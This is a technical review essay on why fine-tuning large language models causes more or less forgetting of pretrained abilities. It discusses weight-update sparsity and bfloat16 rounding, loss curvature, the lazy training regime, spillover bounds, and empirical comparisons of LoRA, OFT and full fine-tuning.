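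Reinforcement learning appeared for a while to preserve most of the pretrained model in another way, by leaving most of its weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. They suggested that this might be why reinforcement learning preserves pretrained abilities better.

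An update that leaves most weights unchanged is called sparse, which is different from being low-rank. A 4096 × 4096 update that changes only the diagonal entries leaves 99.98% of the weights unchanged, but its rank is 4,096, the highest possible. A rank-1 update can change every entry. The updates Mukherjee and colleagues measured were sparse but had more than 99% of the maximum rank.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. On average, these models performed at least as well as the fully trained ones, and over 90% of their weights were the same. They concluded that few weights changed mainly because the models were trained on text similar to what they already produced. In support of this, supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case.

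Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced the sparsity to the number format. Mukherjee and colleagues had studied models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores each number to only about two or three significant decimal digits. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their own training in 32-bit numbers, the model performed identically but the sparsity disappeared. The updates had full rank with every training method they tried.

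*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that bfloat16 can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at high learning rates, and the limit in the paper's experiments was around 0.000005. With common optimisers, one step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, so most steps are far too small to register.

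Whether these small changes persist depends on how the training software stores the weights. If it keeps them only in bfloat16, it discards each small step, and the weight may never move. In an early round of Altaf's experiments, 77–98% of the weights did not change at all for this reason. With 32-bit storage, practically all of them changed. Many systems instead keep a 32-bit master copy and convert it to bfloat16 to run or share the model. The small changes then accumulate in the master copy, but the conversion hides them. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured both copies during reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. In one run, 99.46% of the 32-bit weights changed from one update to the next, but fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 weights did.

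The gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training is nevertheless real. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which can miss changes to very small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the count with a test that accounts for the format's varying precision, and still found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised training. Since rounding hides only small changes, reinforcement learning probably moves most weights by less than supervised training does. The experiment with frozen weights is consistent with this, because freezing a weight makes little difference if rounding was already keeping it unchanged.

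Rounding also makes the near-maximal rank of these updates less informative. Randomly erasing 80% of the entries in a rank-1 update to a large matrix almost certainly leaves an update of full rank. Altaf warns that in the last two training stages of an OLMo 2 model, much of what a simple count of directions picks up may be rounding error.

Measurements of ordinary full fine-tuning are much better evidence that the updates are small than that they are low-rank. The updates have a few strong directions, but the rest of the change is spread over hundreds or thousands of weak ones, even after modest amounts of training. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't leave most directions untouched. If old knowledge survives because of the kind of update full fine-tuning produces, the changes must either be too weak to do much harm or mostly avoid the directions that knowledge depends on.

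## Why would a small change to the weights leave old abilities intact?

Full fine-tuning adjusts nearly every weight, so old abilities can survive it only if most of those adjustments do little harm. One reason to expect this is that near the lowest point of a smooth curve, a small step sideways hardly changes the height.

### The cost of a small step

Take the model's loss L on some old data, such as a sample of pretraining text. Put all the pretrained weights in one long list, θ₀, and all the changes that fine-tuning makes to them in another, δ. If the changes are small, the new loss is approximately

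L(θ₀ + δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

The gradient g holds the slope of the old loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H describes the curvature, meaning how fast those slopes change as the weights move. At a minimum every slope is zero, because otherwise a small step downhill would reduce the loss further. The middle term then vanishes, which leaves

rise in old loss ≈ ½δᵀHδ

This rise in the pretraining loss grows with the square of the step's length. Pretraining didn't minimise the loss on the new task, so that loss still has a slope, and a small step reduces it roughly in proportion to the step's length. A step a tenth as long therefore gives about a tenth of the improvement on the new task but only a hundredth of the rise in the pretraining loss.

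How much a step raises the old loss also depends on its direction. Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 in the sharp direction, but by only ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005 in the flat one. For a language model's loss per token, a rise of 0.5 would multiply perplexity by about 1.6, while a rise of 0.00005 would be undetectable. A step that points mostly in the flat direction can still do harm. If only 1% of its squared length lies in the sharp direction, a step of the same length raises the loss by about 0.005, nearly all of it from that 1%.

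*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the damage from a weight update as half the squared length of the update times the curvature in its direction. The length alone therefore gives only an upper limit on the damage. A small update of length ρ does at most about ½λρ² of damage, where λ is the greatest curvature in any direction (*PLATE*, 2026).

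The typical increase in loss can be far below this limit, because a large model has so many directions. Suppose there are a million, one with a curvature of 100 and the rest with 0.01. The average curvature is then about 0.0101, and a random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.00005, almost the same as if the sharp direction did not exist. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that, in general, the expected increase in loss from a small random step is half its squared length times the average curvature.

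They also estimated curvature in two small open language models, using 100 harmless answers, and found that it was high in a few directions and then fell steeply. Some of this concentration is built into the method, since 100 gradients can't produce more than 100 curved directions. But the decline within those directions supports the idea that a few directions are sharp and many are flat.

### At a minimum, but of what?

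A language model is only roughly at a minimum on any particular slice of old data, because pretraining lowers the average loss over a whole collection of text. At the minimum of that average, the slopes for chemistry papers and for poetry needn't be zero, as long as all the slopes cancel out across the collection. If the loss on chemistry has a slope of 0.1 in the flat direction of the example, a step of 0.1 changes it by 0.01, which is 200 times the increase caused by curvature. The loss can rise or fall, so fine-tuning may improve some old abilities while it damages others. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore treats curvature as the main source of forgetting only once the pretrained model is near a local optimum on the old data.

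One way to avoid the problem is to measure forgetting as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs. This is zero before fine-tuning and can never be negative, so the pretrained model starts exactly at a minimum on any text. The same formula applies, with the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. But KL divergence counts every change in the outputs as forgetting, including harmless changes and improvements.

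*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) instead puts an upper bound on the damage from each training step, without assuming a minimum. The bound is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss on the current batch of new examples. Examples to which the model assigns very low probability can therefore do the most damage, and lowering the learning rate for them lowers the bound.

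The formula also requires δ to be small enough for the approximation to hold. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) restricts its theory to single optimiser steps or short runs for this reason. Watts and colleagues tested the formula on complete fine-tuning runs. They pretrained models with 60 million weights, fine-tuned them on computer code and compared the actual loss on pretraining text with the predicted loss. The prediction was close at low fine-tuning learning rates and became less accurate at higher ones, and also after longer pretraining. Because it was usually too high, it still worked as a rough upper limit on forgetting in these tests.

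Watts and colleagues also changed the curvature deliberately. They pretrained some models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they are disturbed. After both kinds of model had learned the code equally well, the loss on pretraining text had risen by about 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.1 in the sharpness-aware one. The sharpness-aware model had lower curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved it, and they attribute the benefit to this rather than to shorter steps. A late phase of the same training in a billion-weight model reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 35% after instruction tuning, but didn't help after fine-tuning on music data. These experiments are better evidence for the role of curvature than a correlation would be, although the method may also have changed other properties of the models.

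### Random, worst-case and real directions

Small random changes to the weights do little harm, but this is not enough to explain why knowledge survives fine-tuning, which doesn't move the weights in random directions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared different directions in open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Along random directions, benchmark scores barely changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Along a worst-case direction, found by optimisation, scores collapsed at the shortest distance tested.

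Directions from real fine-tuning fell between the two. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's long-context version behaved much like a random one. The direction from one pass of training on Alpaca, an instruction dataset less like the model's earlier training data, damaged abilities sooner.

Chen and colleagues find the flat region, which they call a basin, when they mark the model's written answers as right or wrong, but the loss on text changes smoothly over the same distances. Inside the basin, the model's probabilities and wording shift, but its final answers mostly stay correct.

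Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from a step in any direction. For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over random noise of typical size σ in every weight, the drop is at most

distance moved / (√(2π) × σ)

The limit is far too loose to explain why ordinary fine-tuning is safe. In experiments, Qwen2.5-7B still scored at least 90% of the maximum on a test of refusing harmful requests after noise with σ = 0.003 was added to its weights. Across 7.6 billion weights, noise of that size has a total length of about 260. At the same σ, however, the theorem allows the score to fall to zero once the weights have moved by 0.0075. The instruction-tuned version of this model differs from the original by about 1.5%, or a distance of roughly 26 if a typical weight is about 0.02. That update is about a tenth as long as the noise the model tolerated, but thousands of times too long for the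 theorem to guarantee anything about the score.

Altaf's experiment showed that random noise can be harmful, but the two results are compatible because basins vary in size. Chen and colleagues found narrower basins for coding than for general knowledge in two of their models, and no clear basin in a model with half a billion weights.

Fine-tuning may also begin in harmless directions and then turn into harmful ones. The slope of the new task's loss changes as the weights move, so later steps can move them in directions that the first steps avoided. Springer and colleagues prove that, when the new loss bends the path this way, the distance moved in the sharp directions initially grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The damage therefore initially grows at least as fast as the fourth power, so doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by sixteen. They didn't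 measure the bending in language models because the calculation required too much computation.

### The lazy regime

A related argument starts from the model's outputs instead of its loss. Let f(x; θ) be one output for an input x, such as the score the model gives to a possible answer. If the weights move only a little, then

f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀδ

Here ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. Training is in the lazy, or linearised, regime when this approximation holds and the sensitivities hardly change. The model then learns the new task only by recombining features it already has. This is one precise version of the idea that fine-tuning leaves pretrained knowledge in place.

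In the lazy regime, we can also calculate how learning a new example affects the output for an old input. A gradient-descent step on the new example x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′), so the output for an old input x changes in proportion to ∇f(x)ᵀ∇f(x′), which is called the neural tangent kernel. If the two gradients are at right angles, learning x′ does not change the output for x.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested whether real fine-tuning stays in this regime. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per category. They phrased each task as a blank to fill in so that it resembled pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, the model completed a sentence about it with either "great" or "terrible".

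A classifier built only from the pretrained model's fixed sensitivities performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On eight of them, fine-tuning also met the researchers' tests for lazy training. These tests were fairly lenient because the linearised model had to achieve only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

The exceptions suggest that training stays lazy when the model can already nearly do the task, and Malladi and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks. The fixed-feature classifier did poorly at sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon. With 16 examples per category and plain gradient descent, it reached 56% accuracy, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. Training settings also mattered. On news topics, the classifier did well, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser left the lazy regime, probably because the best-performing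 learning rate was higher than the task required.

Malladi and colleagues also prove that, in the lazy regime, LoRA with a high enough rank has almost the same kernel on the new task's examples as full fine-tuning. This helps explain why LoRA can learn the task as well as full fine-tuning does. If the kernel between new examples and old inputs is also almost the same, LoRA's low rank gives the old outputs no extra protection in this regime.

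In Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, the researchers encourage lazy training by adding a penalty, ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖², that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. For squared loss and gradient descent, they prove that after training for time t

distance moved ≤ 2SE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

E is the model's initial error on the new task and S is the greatest sensitivity of its outputs to the weights. The distance can't exceed 2SE/λ, however long training lasts. Without the penalty, the limit is 2SEt, which grows indefinitely. A second theorem limits the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and a linearised copy. That limit grows with training time even with the penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that long runs remain lazy.

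They tested the penalty by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA on two tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). In the table, "gap" is the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models.

| Penalty strength λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
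| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

With the penalty set to λ = 10, the weights moved much less and accuracy hardly changed, so nearby solutions exist for these tasks. The gap shrank far less than the distance the weights moved. On SST-2, the penalty cut the distance by 87% and the gap by 17%, and a weak penalty made the gap larger. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues show that a penalty can bring fine-tuning closer to the lazy regime, but they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning is already in it. Neither they nor Malladi and colleagues tested what happened to old abilities.

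### Why small edits can still spill over

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, even perfectly lazy training must change old outputs. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on inputs outside the fine-tuning set.

A model with two weights, whose output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, shows the reason. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 1. For this input, the output's sensitivities to the two weights are also (1, 0), so gradient descent raises θ₁ by 1 and leaves θ₂ unchanged. As a side effect, the output for an unrelated input (0.5, 2) rises by 0.5.

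A penalty on movement doesn't solve this. If it halves the change in θ₁, it halves both the unwanted effect and the intended one. Raising θ₁ by 1 and lowering θ₂ by 0.25 avoids the spillover completely, since the first output still rises by 1 and the second doesn't change. But this moves the weights slightly further than gradient descent did, so in this example the smallest update that teaches the new answer is not the one that best protects the old answer.

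The general theorem covers m fine-tuning examples instead of a single input. Their sensitivities span a set of directions called the fine-tuning tangent space, and lazy gradient descent stays almost entirely within it. The tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how strongly movement in this space affects the outputs on other inputs. Its square, γ², is the smallest average squared change in those outputs, over all directions in the space, for a step of length 1 under the linear approximation.

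For a linear model, the lower bound follows in three steps:

1. Let r be the total error that fine-tuning has to correct, and σ the most that a step of length 1 can change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. The weights must then move at least r/σ.
2. Gradient descent makes this move within the tangent space.
3. Every step of length 1 in that space changes the other outputs by at least γ² in average squared terms. The average squared change is therefore at least (γr/σ)².

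In the two-weight example, r and σ are both 1 and γ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.25, the square of the unwanted change. For nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues show that the same bound holds up to a constant factor if the initial error is small enough for training to stay lazy. The proof depends on lazy training because gradient descent could otherwise leave the tangent space and reach a less disruptive solution.

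This is consistent with the second-order argument. If the model fits the old data exactly and the loss is half the squared error, the average squared change in the old outputs per unit step is the curvature of the old loss. The overlap γ² is then the lowest curvature among the directions in which the new examples can push the weights. Steps in flat directions still raise the old loss very little, but the new examples may not push the weights in any flat direction. The bound also shrinks with the square of the correction, so a small correction may cause very little spillover.

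Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on small artificial models, including one with a single attention layer. They trained each model on two populations of inputs, fine-tuned it on a few examples from the first with changed answers, and measured the effect on the second, called spillover. As they increased the number of directions shared by the two populations from none to all six, average spillover rose from 0.006 to 0.149 in the attention model and from 0.003 to 0.156 in a linear model. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the populations shared many directions. Spillover also increased when they spread the second population further from the fine-tuning examples.

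It is uncertain how much this limits fine-tuning of real language models. The theorem covers squared loss, whereas language models normally train on the probability of the correct token, and Awasthi and colleagues didn't measure the overlap in a language model. The bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because more examples add directions to the tangent space and a single harmless direction brings the overlap to zero. The number of directions also multiplies with the number of outputs. A model that scores 100,000 possible tokens at each position could have up to 500 million directions for 100 answers of 50 tokens each, and some of those are probably almost harmless. When the bound is near zero, the theorem guarantees almost no spillover, but the actual spillover could still be large. Even then, the stored knowledge may be recoverable, because spillover is a change in outputs.

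### Protecting the sharp directions during training

If a few sharp directions cause most of the damage, training could avoid them. *CGaLore* (2026), a method for speech recognition models, does this by multiplying the new task's gradient by the inverse of the old task's curvature. If the curvature is 100 in a sharp direction and 0.01 in a flat one, equal slopes would produce a step 10,000 times longer in the flat direction. The exact Hessian is too large to compute for a language model, so practical methods use approximations.

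Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, applied the idea to LoRA. Before fine-tuning, their method, LaLoRA, estimates a curvature Fᵢ for each trainable LoRA weight wᵢ from the squared gradients on a little old data. It then trains on

new-task loss + ½λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,start)²

so that weights with high curvature stay near their starting values and the others can move freely. This estimate ignores interactions between weights. More elaborate estimates that included some of them gave no clear benefit.

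They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school mathematics at rank 16 and measured forgetting on the same three multiple-choice benchmarks as Biderman and colleagues. The pretraining data wasn't public, so they estimated curvature from a single batch of examples from each benchmark. For comparison, they tried penalising all LoRA weights equally. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, with penalty strengths chosen to favour either the new task or the old ones.

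| Method | Old tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Equal penalty, favouring the new task | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Curvature penalty, favouring the new task | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty, favouring the old tasks | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Curvature penalty, favouring the old tasks | 64.9% | 24.0% |

Protecting the high-curvature weights preserved 4 points of accuracy on the old tasks and lowered accuracy on the new one by 0.8 points, which is within the variation between runs. But limiting the movement of all weights equally preserved 2.4 points, more than half as much, without lowering average accuracy on the new task. The curvature estimates made a clear difference only with stronger protection, where the equal penalty lowered new-task accuracy by 6.4 points. Even this comparison is somewhat uncertain, since accuracy in those runs had a standard deviation of 3.6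 points.

In these results, shorter steps reduce forgetting, and choosing their direction allows more learning for the same amount of forgetting, which fits the second-order argument. The results also show that penalizing changes to the weights can be useful even though it can't remove spillover.

The experiment is a favourable test because it used the same benchmarks to estimate curvature and to measure forgetting. Sliwa and colleagues partly addressed this by estimating curvature from one benchmark at a time. Using only the pronoun questions or only the science questions still reduced forgetting on all three benchmarks. But the three test fairly similar everyday and scientific reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a few batches of such questions would protect unrelated knowledge, such as a foreign language or rarely mentioned facts.

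## Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning when both train on the same data for the same time, but it often learns less of the new task too. When researchers compare models that have learned the new task about equally well, LoRA sometimes keeps a large advantage and sometimes has none.

### Code and mathematics

In the best-known comparison, Biderman and colleagues trained the open model Llama-2-7B with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, applied to all the attention and feed-forward matrices at ranks 16, 64 and 256. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning, they made up to 16 passes over either 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers or 103 million tokens of mathematical word problems with solutions.

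They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, or with the GSM8K mathematics problems. They measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice benchmarks covering everyday scenes, pronouns and school science. Each cell in the table gives accuracy (%) on the new task, then on the old ones.

| Training | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
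|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 16.2 / 63.5 | 19.6 / 62.6 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 26.3 / 54.5 |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | 15.8 / 63.7 | 16.3 / 62.7 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 29.3 / 61.8 |
| Programming instructions, 4 passes | 35.8 / 65.2 | 41.7 / 63.2 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 47.0 / 51.2 |
| Mathematical word problems, 4 passes | 58.0 / 61.6 | 62.4 / 60.8 | 62.5 / 59.9 | 64.2 / 59.0 |

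Training on code caused far more forgetting with full fine-tuning than with LoRA at any rank. After 20 billion tokens of Python, the fully fine-tuned model scored 7 points lower on the old tasks than the rank-256 LoRA model, though it also solved more programming problems. The old-task gap was larger after training on programming instructions, and old-task accuracy fell with both methods over repeated passes through the data. After 16 passes, it was 51.7% for rank-256 LoRA and 41.4% for full fine-tuning.

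In mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Of the four datasets, the mathematical web pages caused the least forgetting, perhaps because they are mostly ordinary English sentences, which resemble the pretraining data.

Biderman and colleagues also tested whether two standard ways of preventing overfitting protect old abilities as well as LoRA does. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, and attention dropout randomly disables some of the model's attention connections during training. When trained on programming instructions, models using either method learned and forgot about as much as models given ordinary full fine-tuning, and weight decay began to harm the model in long runs. Models trained with LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot much less.

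But weight decay is a weak baseline here, because it doesn't pull weights towards their pretrained values. A penalty on distance from those values would be a fairer comparison with LoRA. Sliwa and colleagues found that such a penalty reduced forgetting even in models already using LoRA.

### Does LoRA forget less only because it learns less?

A model that hardly changes will neither learn nor forget much. LoRA at rank 16 came close to this when trained on Python code, as its HumanEval score rose only from 14.3% after 0.25 billion tokens to 16.2% after 20 billion. Its good score on old tasks is therefore weak evidence that LoRA protects knowledge while learning.

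To deal with this, Biderman and colleagues plotted old-task accuracy against new-task accuracy at each stage of training. The next table pairs a rank-256 model from their results with a fully fine-tuned model that had learned a similar amount. The cells again give new-task then old-task accuracy (%).

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 22.4 / 61.7 (20 billion tokens) | 21.8 / 59.9 (4 billion tokens) |
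| Mathematical web pages | 20.3 / 62.0 (16 billion tokens) | 22.4 / 62.9 (4 billion tokens) |
| Programming instructions | 49.8 / 63.1 (4 passes) | 49.7 / 44.6 (8 passes) |
| Mathematical word problems | 62.5 / 59.9 (4 passes) | 64.1 / 59.9 (2 passes) |

For continued pretraining on Python, LoRA's advantage in old-task accuracy shrank from 7.2 points to 1.8, and LoRA needed five times as much data to learn the same amount. On both mathematics datasets, full fine-tuning learned slightly more than LoRA without forgetting more. The clear exception was programming instructions, where LoRA had an 18-point advantage at the same HumanEval score. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

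The best time to stop training can also differ between the methods. Biderman and colleagues trained the same model on Tülu-v2-mix, a varied collection of about 326,000 conversations, problems and other examples. Full fine-tuning's accuracy on old tasks was 66.0% after two passes, above LoRA's 64.9–65.3%, but fell to 62.1% after six, below LoRA's 62.9–65.7%. Full fine-tuning had done most of its learning by the second pass, whereas LoRA generally needed four, so comparing both methods after six passes would exaggerate LoRA's practical advantage.

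Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found a close link between learning and forgetting across LoRA ranks. The experiments used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, with ranks from 8 to 256, and trained it for 260 steps on either instructions (a dataset called OpenOrca) or news articles published after the model's pretraining. The measure of forgetting was how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's choice of next token on Wikipedia text. Within each dataset, forgetting was close to a linear function of the fine-tuning loss:

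forgetting ≈ s − c × fine-tuning loss

The constant c was 1.73 for instructions and 1.06 for news. The line explained 94.5% of the variation in forgetting for instructions and 97.4% for news. If this relationship held everywhere, choosing a lower rank or stopping earlier would reduce forgetting only by reducing learning.

Kalajdzievski also fitted a formula for forgetting that uses the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of training steps, N:

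forgetting ≈ F − k[(a/P)^p + (b/N)^q]^ρ

All letters except P and N are fitted constants. More parameters or more steps shrink the bracket, so forgetting rises towards the ceiling F. With the constants for instructions, increasing the rank from 8 to 256 at step 260 raises forgetting from about 0.87 to 0.92. Training from step 50 to step 260 at rank 8 raises it from about 0.71 to 0.87. Within the range tested, training five times as long therefore increased forgetting more than raising the rank 32-fold did.

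The straight line predicted the results for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at much higher ranks, but it underestimated forgetting when Kalajdzievski trained only the top three layers or used IA³, which trains only scaling factors for the model's internal signals. Across all these additional runs, the line explained only 18.5% of the variation, while the formula with P and N explained 87.1%. The fine-tuning method can therefore affect forgetting even when the fine-tuning loss is the same.

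Like KL divergence, Kalajdzievski's measure counts harmless changes as forgetting. After one fine-tuning run on instructions, the model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the original model on only 67.2% of them, because it had started getting some questions wrong and others right. A close link between learning and this kind of change therefore doesn't show that learning is as closely linked to lost knowledge.

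Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on models with similar final accuracy. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions and checking facts. They used LoRA ranks from 1 to 64 and measured forgetting by how much worse the model predicted hidden words in a sample of its pretraining text. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA on all six tasks.

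On four of the tasks, LoRA's accuracy was within about a point of full fine-tuning's at every rank. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% and LoRA reached 86.8–87.4%. On the two common-sense tasks, the gap was as large as 3.7 points. These results are good evidence that LoRA's advantage doesn't come only from learning less. They don't directly contradict Kalajdzievski's line, though, because models with the same accuracy can have different fine-tuning losses. For instance, a fully fine-tuned model could give the same answers with more confidence.

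### Newer models and other ways to restrict the update

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and several related methods on two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the models for four passes over worked solutions in mathematics or medicine. Their general score averages tests of following instructions, answering factual questions and reasoning. The table shows changes for the Qwen model in percentage points.

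| Method | Trained parameters | Mathematics | General, after mathematics | Medicine | General, after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | +15.3 | −12.7 | +7.3 | −12.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20 million | +7.2 | −7.8 | +1.6 | −10.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 81 million | +10.1 | −8.8 | +3.1 | −11.5 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 20 million | +9.2 | −22.2 | −20.2 | −28.9 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | 18 million | +11.6 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −4.6 |
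| OFT, blocks of 128 | 72 million | +12.5 | −10.0 | +6.0 | −10.1 |

LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning here, but it also learned much less. After medical training at rank 8, it gained less than a quarter as much as full fine-tuning but lost nearly as much general ability. On the Llama model, however, LoRA's mathematics scores fell below their starting point, and it lost 15–17 points of general ability, compared with 13 for full fine-tuning.

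The other methods show that low rank alone doesn't protect old abilities. PiSSA is a version of LoRA that starts its two thin matrices from the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. After mathematics training, it lost almost three times as much general ability as ordinary LoRA with the same rank and number of trained parameters.

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) had the best results on Qwen, although its updates generally have high rank. It multiplies each pretrained matrix by another matrix that acts like a rotation, which leaves the singular values unchanged. The block size sets how many coordinates it can rotate together. With blocks of 32, OFT learned more mathematics than LoRA and forgot much less. With blocks of 128, it learned a little more but forgot almost four times as much, so OFT also has a trade-off between learning and forgetting.

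Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for full fine-tuning and another for all the restricted methods, and ran each experiment once. Some methods might have done better with their own settings, so the ranking is less certain than the precise scores suggest.

Some of the measured forgetting in these experiments may also be a failure to answer in the expected form. In additional tests after mathematics training, the Llama models scored only 12–15% on the pronoun benchmark with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that had lost all knowledge of pronouns should still score about 50% by guessing. More likely, the models wrote long solutions that ran out of space or didn't state an answer the scoring program could recognise.

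Changing the training method affected forgetting more than switching to LoRA did. With reinforcement learning on mathematics, full fine-tuning raised Qwen's mathematics score by 12.3 points and LoRA raised it by 11.6. General scores rose slightly with both, by 1.7 and 1.3 points. In medicine, however, general scores still fell by about 4 points with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and medical scores barely improved.

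Huang and colleagues also tested whether supervised fine-tuning moves the weights further than it needs to. They took the final update and applied only a fraction t of it:

W = W_pretrained + tΔW

Setting t = 0 gives the original model, and t = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between shrink the update without changing its rank or directions. For both full fine-tuning and LoRA-type methods, applying only part of the update often recovered general ability while keeping much of the improvement on the new task, so the full update was larger than the best compromise between the two.

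The curvature argument may explain this, since it implies that halving an update removes about three-quarters of the damage. The improvement on the new task may shrink much less, especially if the full update is already past the point of diminishing returns. Stopping training early didn't have the same effect, as checkpoints saved during training followed a different path and didn't reach the best combinations of scores on the new and old tasks.

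For OFT, the method of shrinking the update mattered. The final model trained with blocks of 32 scored 46.9% on mathematics and 44.4% on general tests. Scaling its weight update linearly to 30% lowered both scores to 43.9%. Reducing the strength of the rotations instead gave 45.8% on mathematics and 48.6% on general tests, with the general score above the original model's 47.0%. A smaller linear update therefore isn't always safer than a larger one that preserves the structure of the matrix.

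### What rank, learning rate, α and choice of layers contribute

Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning usually change several things at once. LoRA limits the rank of the update, but it also scales the update by α, tends to use a higher learning rate and may train fewer layers. Any of these can affect how much the model learns and forgets.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, is the most systematic study of when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. It covers Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, with a search for the best learning rate in each case. In supervised training on typical instruction and reasoning data, LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning if it adapted all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and had enough trainable parameters for the amount of information in the data. It still did worse than full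 fine-tuning with large batches, at any rank.

Under these conditions, LoRA doesn't generally learn less than full fine-tuning, so less learning couldn't explain a difference in forgetting. But Thinking Machines measured only learning, so the study doesn't show whether LoRA would still forget less.

In Thinking Machines' supervised runs, low-rank models initially learned as fast as full fine-tuning but then fell behind, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner. Rank therefore acts partly as a limit on capacity. Reinforcement learning needed very little capacity, and even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives about 320,000 bits of information at one bit per attempt. A rank-1 update to Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters.

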